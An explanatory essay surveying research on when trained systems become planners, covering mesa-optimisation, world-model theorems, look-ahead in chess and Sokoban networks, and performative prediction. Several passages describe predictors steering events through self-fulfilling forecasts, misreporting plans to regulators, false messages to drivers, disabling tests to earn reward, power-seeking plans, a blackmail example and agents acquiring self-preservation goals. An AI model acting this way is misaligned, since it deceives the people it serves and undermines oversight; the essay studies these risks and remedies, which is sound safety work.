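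Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective a system uses in its search from its "behavioural objective", the one an ideal observer would infer from its actions. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap. The function that fitted the twitching robot is an objective of this kind, and they agree that it's neither interesting nor useful.

Their definition of an optimiser is narrower than that of a consequentialist agent because it requires an explicit objective, which a system that compares forecasts by some more tangled internal process might lack. It's also wider, because the system need not choose anything for its effects. A program that searches for the shortest proof of a theorem is an optimiser, even if it doesn't predict what will happen when somebody reads the proof. Hubinger and colleagues worry about a system that pushes hard towards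 a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search makes coherent objectives likely, but concede in a footnote that it's unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

### The work and the engine

Readers of a 2021 conversation between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued over whether to look first at a system's internal structure. One commenter was puzzled by the idea that consequentialists "funnel" history towards particular outcomes, because history happens only one way. The possibilities being narrowed must therefore exist in somebody's model, either ours or the system's.

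The commenter proposed separate terms for the two readings. An outcome pump brings about some outcome from a wide range of starting points and is recognised by its results. A consequentialist is defined by its structure. It predicts outcomes, evaluates them and selects actions accordingly, or something in its history did so. A competent consequentialist is also an outcome pump. The converse, that any outcome pump must be a consequentialist, is a more substantial claim. Fires and black holes look like counterexamples, so the commenter suggested that the claim might hold only for some pumps, such as those that can be redirected to a new target.

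Yudkowsky answered that they should discuss powerful outcome pumps before "consequentialists" in this sense. He compared this to physics, where he thought one should understand work before engines. A commenter guessed that physics had developed the other way round, with the general concept of work growing out of the study of particular engines.

An evaluator can measure how reliably a system brings about an outcome and ignore the mechanism if conditions will stay the same. The mechanism matters when conditions will change, because a planner might look for a way round a new obstacle, whereas a fire gets past a new firebreak only by luck.

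#### Whether behaviour implies architecture

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* reports that the researcher Scott Garrabrant had already asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, which is the question behind this dispute. He had in mind an architecture with something like a world model, a goal and a search for outputs that the model predicts will lead to the goal.

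A giant table listing a good action for every possible situation would behave like an agent without searching. Garrabrant doesn't count it as a direct counterexample to his conjecture, because there may be no way to fill in such a table without a search. His longer version of the conjecture therefore allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program, in its history, or in the process that brought it to our attention. When a commenter raised the *Sphex* wasp, which repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus, Garrabrant said he wanted a definition broad enough to include evolution.

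This version may be true, but it's of little use for evaluating a trained network. Every trained network was produced by a search, namely training, so the conjecture would hold whether or not the network itself plans.

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* asks the more tractable question of when the behaviour implies the structure. *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* takes a small step towards an answer. It represents policies as finite automata, simple machines with a fixed number of internal states, and proves that all policies meeting certain standards of robustness share a structural feature. This is a long way from showing that they contain a world model or a search.

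### What broad competence proves

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a world model must be present in any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals. They make these assumptions:

1. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of an action's results never change.
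2. The agent has at least two actions, sees the complete state, and always does the same thing given the same goal and history.
3. Its goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen eventually, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between such sequences. The longest sequence has *n* sub-goals.
4. For every goal up to that length, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any policy could have.

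Let *P* be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to some other state. The theorem states that one can calculate an estimate of it, $\hat P$, from the agent's policy alone, with

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For *P* = 0.75, the largest possible errors are as follows.

| Agent's success rate | 101 sub-goals | 1,001 sub-goals |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% of the best possible | 0.065 | 0.020 |
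| At least 10% of the best possible | 0.19 | 0.061 |

The second row is more surprising because even an agent that is quite bad at achieving its goals must encode an accurate model if the goals are long enough.

#### Recovering the model from bets

The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals and watching which alternative it pursues. Suppose an observer doesn't know that the mouse on the ice moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75. The observer gives the mouse the goal of either moving left first and then succeeding in *at most k* of 20 attempts to go right from the middle square, or moving right first and then succeeding in *more than k*. The first move doesn't count as an attempt. The mouse can't influence how slippery the ice is, so its first move is a bet on the likelier alternative.

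| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* | Better opening move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 21% | 79% | Right |
| 14 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 15 | 59% | 41% | Left |
| 16 | 77% | 23% | Left |

As the observer raises *k*, a perfect mouse switches its opening move at 15, so the observer estimates 15/20 = 0.75. A mouse whose success rate may be up to 30% lower than the best possible rate could still open to the right at 15, because 41% is just over 70% of 59%. It would then switch at 16, and the observer would estimate 0.80.

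Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents that break the fourth assumption. They generated random environments with 20 states and five actions, and trained agents on records of random actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the accuracy of the estimates. The estimates were still accurate on average, and their error shrank as the goals got longer, at about the rate the theorem would predict.

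#### Why short-sighted agents escape

The theorem gives no useful bound when *n* is 1, and a second theorem shows why. Suppose an agent only ever has to reach a given state with its next action. It needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. It will choose the motorway over the back road whether their chances are 99% and 98% or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover even a rough estimate of the probabilities from such an agent's policy. A system that looks one step ahead may still have a world model, but it doesn't need one to succeed.

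#### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its world model to plan, and Richens and colleagues say so. An agent "contains" a world model in their sense if someone who knows its policy could work out the model. Garrabrant's giant table would therefore contain one if it listed a good action for every goal and history, since an observer could work out the same probabilities from the actions it lists for the same bets. Whoever filled in the table needed that information, but the table itself doesn't search over plans.

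An extension of the theorem makes the gap between its result and planning clearer. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the assumptions that the agent sees the complete state and never acts at random. For the theorem to apply to an agent that can randomise, the agent has to achieve more than half of the best possible success rate. A mouse that tosses a coin to choose its opening move wins half its bets without knowing anything about the ice, because one of the two alternatives always comes true.

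Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. The observer can ask the mouse to bet either on several successes in a row or on a single slip. A perfect mouse bets on four successes over the slip, because their probability is 0.75⁴, or about 0.32, and the slip's is 0.25. It bets on the slip over five successes, which have a probability of about 0.24. From these two bets, the observer can conclude that the unknown number is between 0.72 and 0.76.

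Cifuentes acknowledges that the result for agents with limited sight is odd, since it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. It holds because the goals in the proof have no deadline, so after the opening bet the agent can wander at random until it has made enough attempts. The agent needs some arithmetic to place the bet but no plan afterward, and it may even achieve the goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false, and that an agent with goals about what it observes, instead of about the real states, wouldn't need to know the underlying world.

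So broad competence at goals that take many steps is good evidence of a world model, at least in environments like these. Researchers have to examine how a system computes its actions to find out whether it searches over plans.

### Looking ahead in a chess network

A network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact from the activations. Richens and colleagues point out that some of the knowledge may be in the probe instead of the network. The network may also represent a future move without using it to choose an action. A stronger test is to change the representation and see whether the action changes too.

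Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did both in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written search. They removed the search and kept the network, which takes in a position and gives a probability for each legal move. Without the search, the network still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Leela normally receives earlier positions as well. According to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), a later study of the same network, Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned a version that sees only the current position, which makes it simpler to construct altered positions for the experiments.

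The researchers wanted chess positions that are hard to play by rules of thumb. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept the roughly 22,500 that a stronger version of Leela could solve and a weaker version could not. Each puzzle has one winning first move, followed by the opponent's reply and the first player's second move. In one example, White gives up a knight, a pawn takes it, and a rook delivers checkmate.

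The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could change them one square at a time. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position that changed the strong network's choice but hardly affected the weak one's. Then they ran the network on the original puzzle and replaced its activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered position.

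The square where the player's *second* move would land was unusually important for the first move. Replacing its activations in the tenth of the 15 layers lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Three squares were obvious candidates for a large effect: this one, the landing square of the first move, and the square where the positions differed. Among the other 61 squares, the most influential one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

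The researchers also found a component in the twelfth layer that often carries information from the landing square of the second move back to the landing square of the first. Setting a single number in this component to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting its other 4,095 numbers to zero together had a much smaller effect. In positions where the network found a single best line, a probe on its activations predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

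Changing what the network represented about a future move therefore changed its present move, mostly by making it less likely to find the winning move. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network would carry out a different plan if they inserted one. They also studied only the winning line, so the results don't show whether the network compares several lines, as a search would. They chose the puzzles to make look-ahead likely and don't claim that the network uses it in every position. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects are weaker in the rest.

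Something else in the same network may also override look-ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that this happens in a chess-playing neural network, where learned priors, the tendencies a network picks up in training, override look-ahead. Such a network could work out a good line and still play a more familiar move. An evaluator who finds look-ahead in a system should therefore also check how often it determines the action.

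### Plans in Sokoban networks

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around walls and onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game on an 8 by 8 grid with four boxes. "Model-free" means that the network's designers gave it no explicit world model or planning algorithm. The network has a memory, however, and updates its activations three times before each move.

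Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by those plans when it acts. They looked for evidence of each condition in turn.

To look for plans, they trained probes to read, for every square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the next box will leave it. The probes did far better on the network's activations than similar probes did on the picture of the board, so the probes weren't computing the answers themselves. The readings, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

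The plans also changed as the network computed. Several paths grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some examples the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the plans predicted its later moves more accurately. This is reasonable evidence that the network improves its plans, but the evidence that it does so by evaluating them comes mainly from examples the researchers picked out and described.

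To see whether the plans influenced the player, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the player normally takes, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the player then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also added random patterns of similar size.

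| Layer changed | Player's route, learned patterns | Player's route, random patterns | Box's route, learned patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This goes further than the chess experiment, because the researchers wrote in a particular plan and the player usually carried it out. However, they renewed the "never" patterns at every step rather than intervening once. Random patterns also sent the player down the long route about three times in ten, with wide variation from one set to another, so disturbing those squares has some effect whatever the pattern. The gap between learned and random patterns is too large for this to be the whole explanation, except perhaps for boxes in the first layer, where the gap is narrowest.

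The network's training provides further support. Bush and colleagues saved copies of the network at regular intervals and found that it began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could read its plans well.

#### How the network builds a path

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes part of the mechanism in a recurrent network that also learned Sokoban without a built-in model. The network stores future moves in particular sets of activations, called path channels. Its weights include small filters that encode how each move changes a position. If a path has a box going right from one square, the filter for "right" extends the path to the next square. Other filters work backwards from the targets.

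When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values appear in the path channels at that point. The same filters carry these values back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another path can form. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as a form of backtracking, and they describe the filters as part of a learned model of how moves change the board.

Together, the two studies give good evidence that training can produce a planner that nobody programmed. Such a network has part of a world model, it extends and abandons possible paths, and, at least in Bush and colleagues' network, changing the plan changes the action. It is less certain whether such a network also meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because the probes tested for plans, not for an explicit objective by which the network scores them. The networks also plan in a tiny domain of boxes, walls and targets, and Bush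 and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

The evidence for language models is less clear. In the maze experiments on GPT-OSS-20B, replacing the activity of one layer at a time never changed the model's move, so no single layer seems to hold a plan that an experimenter could replace as cleanly as in Sokoban.

### Plans written in words

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and the text often looks like planning. Bush and colleagues compare how their network revises its plans to the self-correction in the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained largely by reinforcement learning.

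Written reasoning is easier to inspect than activations because an evaluator can read it without a probe. It can also influence what follows, because the model takes in its own earlier text when it produces the next word. If a language-model agent lists three options, predicts what each will lead to and then chooses the one with the best predicted outcome, the search may take place in the text. The agent as a whole could then be a planner even if nothing like a search happens within a single step of the network.

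A model's written plan may have little to do with what it then does. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure the blocks again, but it didn't. A model trained on many human plans can produce a convincing one by predicting the text that usually comes next.

The Sokoban test can also be applied to text. Suppose an agent has written that it will take the left corridor because the right one is longer. An experimenter can swap the two lengths in the text, leave the maze as it is, hide the original calculation and let the agent continue. If it now goes right, the written forecast was helping to select the action. If it still goes left without comment, something else probably selected it. The agent might also notice that the new lengths are wrong and correct them. That would suggest that it checks its forecasts against the maze, but would not show how it originally chose.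 The experimenter would need many trials, and edits to irrelevant sentences for comparison, because any change to the text can alter what a language model does next.

A lack of written planning is weak evidence that a system does not plan. The chess and Sokoban networks write nothing, yet researchers found look-ahead in the chess network and plans in the Sokoban network. A language model that answers without writing out its reasoning may have compared several outcomes in its activations, or it may have compared none.

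## Telling a planner from a predictor

A system can have a world model and look many steps ahead without being a planner. A travel-time service might simulate what every driver in town will do at each junction for the next hour, and use this to estimate a trip at 40 minutes. It is a predictor if its training favoured estimates that matched the actual travel times. If training had favoured estimates that got drivers home sooner, the service could have become a planner, using the same simulation to choose estimates by their effect on traffic.

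### Seeing and doing

To train a predictor, developers search for a rule *f* with the lowest expected error, for instance

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-Y)^2\big],$$

where *X* is what the system observes and *Y* is what it has to forecast. This treats the target as fixed. Whichever rule the search settles on, the same *X* and *Y* turn up with the same probabilities. A planner looks for the action *a* with the best expected result:

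$$\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\big[v(Y)\mid do(a)\big].$$

The *do* notation comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who works on causation. It means that the system makes *a* happen rather than noticing that *a* has happened, and the two can give very different numbers.

Suppose half the days in a coastal town are dry and half are wet. On dry days nine drivers in ten take the coast road for the view, and on wet days only one in ten does.

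| Average minutes | Coast road | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 30 | 28 |
| Wet day | 60 | 50 |
| Cars seen on this road | 33 | 47.8 |
| Cars sent down this road on a random day | 45 | 39 |

A car on the coast road is evidence of a dry day, so

$$\mathbb{E}[T\mid \text{coast}]=0.9\times 30+0.1\times 60=33,$$

but sending a car there doesn't dry the road:

$$\mathbb{E}[T\mid do(\text{coast})]=0.5\times 30+0.5\times 60=45.$$

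If we know only that a car is on the coast road, 33 minutes is the right forecast of its travel time. A route service that used the same figure to give directions would send everyone along the coast, even though the motorway is faster in any weather.

A predictor can also learn the bottom row if some of its data come from cars assigned to a road at random. It could then predict the result of each action, but it would still be a predictor as long as nothing used those predictions to pick an action.

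Publishing a forecast is also an action, though, because it can affect the outcome being predicted, which is then no longer a fixed target. For this reason, *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes deploying a predictive model as an intervention in Pearl's sense.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Researchers call such forecasts performative, a term that Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced to machine learning in 2020. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) points out that the effect can make a forecast either come true or prove false. Users click on what a recommender ranks highly, which makes its prediction come true, but drivers who follow a traffic forecast can jam the road it recommended.

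The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought economic forecasting was impossible because a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), later scholars answered that if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, at least one forecast will match the outcome it causes. But there may be more than one such forecast.

Take a bank whose depositors read the forecasts. After a reassuring forecast of 30%, it fails with probability 0.3. After an alarming forecast of 98%, people rush to withdraw their money and it fails with probability 0.98. Both forecasts are accurate. If the forecast and the true probability are both *p*, the expected squared error is

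$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p),$$

which is 0.21 for the reassuring forecast and about 0.02 for the alarming one. A forecaster that planned over its score would therefore issue the alarming forecast and cause the failure. Every number it published would pass an audit.

The bank example is a self-fulfilling prophecy in the ordinary sense. A discussion of *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* concluded that such a prophecy needs at least two possible forecasts, each of which would come true if made. A forecast that the sun will rise tomorrow doesn't qualify, because the opposite forecast wouldn't come true. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that it is always possible to predict social events accurately and efficiently, however the predictions affect them, and also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. An accurate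 track record therefore can't rule out that a system is steering events.

#### Steering with inaccurate forecasts

People usually score forecasters with a proper scoring rule, a formula such as squared error that gives an honest report the best expected score. This guarantee assumes that forecasts don't affect events. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes an explicit 1956 statement of this assumption.

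*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines forecasts that influence the events they predict. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where only one forecast would be accurate but a different forecast scores best. Under fairly mild assumptions about how events respond to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%.

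Consider a calmer bank, where each extra percentage point in the forecast adds only a fifth of a point to the chance of failure. If *q(p)* is the probability of failure after forecast *p*, let

$$q(p)=0.24+0.2p.$$

The only accurate forecast is 30%, with an expected squared error of 0.21. But a forecast of 23.3% lowers the chance of failure to 28.7%, and its expected error is 0.207. The forecaster gives up a little accuracy to make the event easier to predict. In this example the gap between truth and report at the best-scoring forecast is

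$$q(p)-p=0.2\times\left(\tfrac12-p\right),$$

the forecast's influence times its distance from 50%. The steering happens to help this bank. For a bank whose accurate forecast was 70%, the same incentive would push the chance of failure up.

Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 randomly generated ways the world could respond to a forecast, each with five possible outcomes. The best-scoring forecast was an average distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. These were toy models with linear responses, so they show only that the errors needn't be tiny.

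### Which kinds of training reward steering

In Abram Demski's story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019), people at a company argue over whether their prediction machine will learn to bring about the events it forecasts. A good deal depends on how they train it. Write *E(p, q)* for the expected squared error of forecast *p* when the true probability is *q*. A small change in the forecast affects the error in two ways:

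$$\frac{dE}{dp}=\underbrace{2(p-q)}_{\text{forecast closer to outcome}}+\underbrace{(1-2p)\,q'(p)}_{\text{outcome easier to forecast}}.$$

Only the second term rewards steering, and some training methods leave it out.

Treutlein and Hudson cover the main ones in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. Training on historical data omits it because the forecasts can't affect past outcomes. Ordinary gradient descent on live data omits it too, because each update treats the outcome as fixed and moves the forecast towards it. In the nervous bank example, a system trained this way would settle at 30% or 98%, depending on where it started. It could still reach the disastrous forecast, but not because that forecast scores better.

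Methods that try out whole forecasts and keep the ones that score well include both terms. Treutlein and Hudson give the example of Q-learning, which here would build a table of the average score that follows each possible forecast. For the bank, the table would list an error of 0.21 for a forecast of 30% and 0.02 for 98%, so the system would pick 98%. Policy gradients, which strengthen outputs in proportion to the reward that follows them, have the same effect.

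Retraining a model on data it helped produce can also change the world a lot without any steering in this sense. In Hardt's example, a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions. Suppose people would watch a video for 4 minutes on its quality alone, and promotion adds half a minute for each minute predicted. If the model starts by predicting 0 minutes, it predicts 4, 6, 7 and 7.5 minutes after successive rounds of retraining, and its predictions approach 8. Watch time nearly doubles, even though each round only fits the model to the latest data.

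If promotion added a minute and a half for each minute predicted, the predictions would grow without limit. Hardt proves that a penalty on large predictions can stop this. With a suitable penalty, the predictions would settle at 8 minutes again, though people would then watch for 16. The predictions would be far too low but would still rank videos by quality.

#### Hidden incentives

Developers can reintroduce the steering term without meaning to. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a system that forecast two random numbers, both zero on average. Forecasting more than 0.5 for one of them was a mistake, but it made the other easier to forecast at the next step. Systems trained with plain gradient descent did not learn to exploit this. The paper then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side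 and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often came to make the mistake. The procedure compared learners after their earlier forecasts had changed the task, so it favoured those that had made the task easier.

In their other test, an agent played rounds against its own previous move. Defecting raised its score by half a point in the current round but lowered it by a full point in the next. The researchers trained the agent to care only about the current round, so it should have defected. But Q-learning, with no population of learners, cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. An agent that is already cooperating mostly sees rounds that follow cooperation, which score higher, so cooperation looks as good as defection. This is the same mistake as in the coast-road example, with good rounds coinciding with cooperation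 as dry days did with the coast road. The agent therefore behaved as if it were investing in the future, although it never forecast it.

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news recommender in which showing an article increased readers' interest in its topic. With population-based training, the recommender became more accurate and changed readers' interests faster and further. A recommender trained this way could be pseudo-consequentialist, because the outer selection keeps any influence on readers that improved accuracy, and no individual learner has to predict that influence. A company that tries ten recommenders on live users and keeps the most accurate one is doing a similar selection by hand.

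A predictor could also become a planner in ways that don't depend on the training signal. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) lists the possibility that a model learns to search over possible predictions for the one with the best expected score. On historical data, this search would give the same answers as honest forecasting. The answers would differ only when the model was in use and could tell that people were acting on them.

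### Removing the incentive

One remedy is to change the scoring rule. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model of yes-or-no forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for two outcomes, if we can put a limit on the forecast's influence, some rule keeps the best-scoring report as close to the truth as we like. They also prove that the penalty for a given error under such a rule must vary enormously with the probability in question. A human expert might lose millions for a mistake near two thirds and a few cents for the same mistake near one half. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even a rule that secures an accurate report can score one accurate forecast higher than another, which was the problem in the nervous bank example.

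Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle removes the influence instead. Suppose a random device hides the bank forecast on one day in twenty, and the system gets a score only for those days. The system can't then improve its score by frightening depositors, because they never see the forecasts that are scored. But it learns to predict what happens when nobody has read its forecast, so a regulator still doesn't know what will happen after publication.

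A regulator could also ask for conditional forecasts, such as "what happens if we choose this rescue plan?" These account for the forecast's effect through the choice of plan, but the predictor can now influence which plan the regulator chooses. Hudson illustrates this problem with an example from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm. Suppose plan A would save the bank with probability 0.5 and plan B with probability 0.25, and the predictor's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened.

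- If it is honest, the regulator picks A, and its expected score is ln 0.5 = −0.69.
- If it claims that A works only 20% of the time, the regulator picks B. Its forecast for B is honest, and its expected score is 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56.

The lie about A carries no penalty, since nobody finds out what A would have done. The regulator ends up with the worse plan because that plan's result is easier to predict.

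Hudson's solution is to use two predictors and reward each with its own score minus the other's. The regulator believes the more favourable report on each plan. If both predictors report that A works 20% of the time, either can do better by reporting the true probability. The regulator then picks A, and the accurate predictor beats the other by 0.22 on average. A predictor no longer gains by making the result easier to predict, because its opponent benefits equally. Hudson proves that in equilibrium the regulator gets the best plan, and that among symmetric scoring rules, which don't build in a preference for particular outcomes, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

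The proof assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities. In experiments with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained without the competition steered the choice towards predictable actions, and models trained with it didn't. Hudson notes that the result still needs testing on real-world data. The uniqueness theorem also means that a developer is unlikely to get honest conditional forecasts by accident.

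### Predicting people who plan

Some predictors produce plans because they are predicting a planner. For example, if a driver has to catch a ferry and the bridge on the way has closed, a service that predicts the car's next turn has to find the detour the driver will find. Arbital applies this to AI, arguing that a system that imitates a human reasoning about consequences must represent that reasoning internally.

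The pseudonymous writer janus built a view of language models on this idea in the essay "Simulators" (2022). In this view, a model trained to continue text is a simulator, somewhat like the laws of physics, and the characters in its text are like events that happen under those laws. A character can scheme to win an election without the model having a goal about who wins, and the same model will write the rival's speech a paragraph later.

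An experimenter can test for the difference by separately changing the driver's aims and what the prediction controls. If the prompt says that the driver wants to miss the ferry, the predicted turn should change, because the driver's plan has changed. The experimenter can also keep the driver's aims the same, let the prediction control a set of traffic lights, and tell the model so. A pure predictor should give the same answer whatever the lights do, unless they affect the driver, while a planner that cared about the traffic would adjust its answer. With language models, the result needs careful interpretation, because people write differently when their words control something, and a good predictor of human text will imitate that.

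Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues explored how to use such models safely in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). A user might ask for a brilliant paper on AI safety by describing a future in which someone has written it. The model then has to predict who would write such a paper in that future, and the most likely author might be another AI, possibly one with bad intentions. If the model predicts that author's text accurately, the text will reflect the author's intentions.

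It may matter little to the person who receives a text whether the plan behind it belongs to the model or to a character the model is imitating. If a company connects the model to a mail server and asks it to continue the correspondence of a ruthless negotiator, the emails still have effects in the world. The plan is easier to remove than a goal in the model's weights, because a different prompt would replace the character. But while that prompt is in place, the company is running a system that chooses emails much as the negotiator would.

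### Asking for a plan that works

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that developers build "tools" instead of agents. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but doesn't try to make the driver take it.

The route service does choose directions by their predicted outcomes, so it is a planner over journeys. Karnofsky's distinction concerns something narrower. The service picks the route *r* with the highest

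$$\mathbb{E}[v\mid do(\text{car takes } r)],$$

on the supposition that the driver will follow it. A more worrying service would pick the message *m* with the highest

$$\mathbb{E}[v\mid do(\text{screen shows } m)].$$

Suppose the back road would save 10 minutes, and 60% of drivers take it when the screen shows an honest comparison. If the screen falsely announces that the bridge has closed, 95% take it. The honest message saves an average of 6 minutes per driver, and the lie saves 9.5. The lie is therefore useful to a service that plans over messages, but not to one that plans over routes. Developers could turn a route planner into a message planner without noticing, by rewarding it for how soon its users actually arrive.

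Gwern Branwen's essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016) replies that agents will outcompete tools. A person who has to approve each step slows the system down, so its owners will be tempted to let it act without approval. Agents can also become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to collect and which computations to run.

A different objection is that a tool's plans may be dangerous even if the tool isn't trying to achieve anything. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a post by the LessWrong writer Raemon, presents this objection as a reconstructed conversation with the researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth claims that if every possible plan for curing cancer were ranked by how likely it is to work, most plans near the top would involve acquiring resources and power, and that most ways of doing so are bad for people. Specifying "gain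 power" takes far less information than specifying everything people care about. The argument doesn't require an agent, because the danger comes from the search for plans that work.

A commenter asked what happens to the argument if we replace "cure cancer" with "beat a grandmaster at chess", since chess programs find winning moves without seizing anything. The commenter thought the argument probably also fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis, and granted for the sake of discussion that it works for taking over the galaxy. That leaves open whether it works for curing cancer. Another commenter suggested that danger depends on how difficult a task is and how entangled it is with the real world, which sounds right but gives no threshold for either.

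A chess program is safe partly because it can only output moves. One commenter imagined asking a question-answering system without that restriction for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster. The system suggests asking him how his trip to Madrid went. He realises that the questioner knows about his affair, so he deliberately loses.

The weak point in the argument is the list. A language model that predicts what an oncologist would propose draws on plans that people have written, and few of those involve seizing power. This offers less protection the further a developer pushes the system from "a plan like the ones experts write" towards "the plan with the highest chance of success". The chess commenter made the related point that highly agentic systems might do such tasks best, but less agentic ones might still do them very well, so training for very good performance needn't produce highly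 agentic systems. Arbital is more pessimistic, and points out that many proposals for using question-answering systems involve asking them for plans that people then carry out, which brings back much of the planning that people meant to leave out.

### What training selects for in language models

Pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of existing text, closely fits the definition of a predictor. The model gives a probability to each possible next word, and training raises the probability of the word that actually came next. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the measure of error is the logarithmic scoring rule with its sign reversed. The text is already written, so the model's prediction can't change it. If developers scored a model on its predictions of text it was writing itself, it could get a perfect score by repeating one word forever, but ordinary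 pre-training doesn't reward this.

Some of the text that models write ends up in later training data. Hardt extends the retraining analysis to this loop and works out when repeated training on a mixture of human and generated text eliminates the original model's influence. As with the video platform, each round of training treats its data as fixed. Models can therefore shape their successors even when nothing has selected their words for that purpose.

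In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a person or a program rates it, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. When people do the rating, training favours answers for their effect on the raters. In the 2025 work on DeepSeek-R1, the developers instead rewarded correct final answers to mathematics problems and code that passed its tests. The answer to a mathematics problem still has to match a fixed target, but the reasoning before it does not, and training strengthens a line of reasoning when a correct answer follows. Reinforcement learning therefore selects some of the model's words for what they lead to, even if they lead only to more of its own words.

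Training on tasks with tools widens the range of effects that can earn reward. A command that changes a file earns reward because the program later passes its tests, and a command that disables the tests could earn the same reward.

| Stage | What gets an output favoured | Effects that count |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | It matches the next word in stored text | None |
| Training on human ratings | Raters prefer it | On the rater |
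| Training on checked answers | A correct answer follows | On the model's own later text |
| Training on tasks with tools | The task succeeds | On files, programs and whatever else the task includes |
| Use in an agent loop | Whatever rule the loop applies | Depends on the loop |

Reinforcement learning changes what training selects for, before anyone puts the model in an agent loop, but the trained model may still be acting from habit rather than planning.

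An agent loop that runs the first command the model suggests lets the model's output affect the world, but adds no new step for choosing between commands. If the loop instead has the model predict the results of five commands and runs the one with the best predicted result, the whole system is a planner, even if the model was trained only to predict the next word.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants developers to build predictors rather than planners. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he co-wrote, argues that very capable agents could acquire goals nobody intended, including self-preservation. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals in the world. One part generates theories to explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions. Both are meant to express uncertainty, so that the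 system doesn't commit to one theory when several fit. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero the same year to develop the idea.

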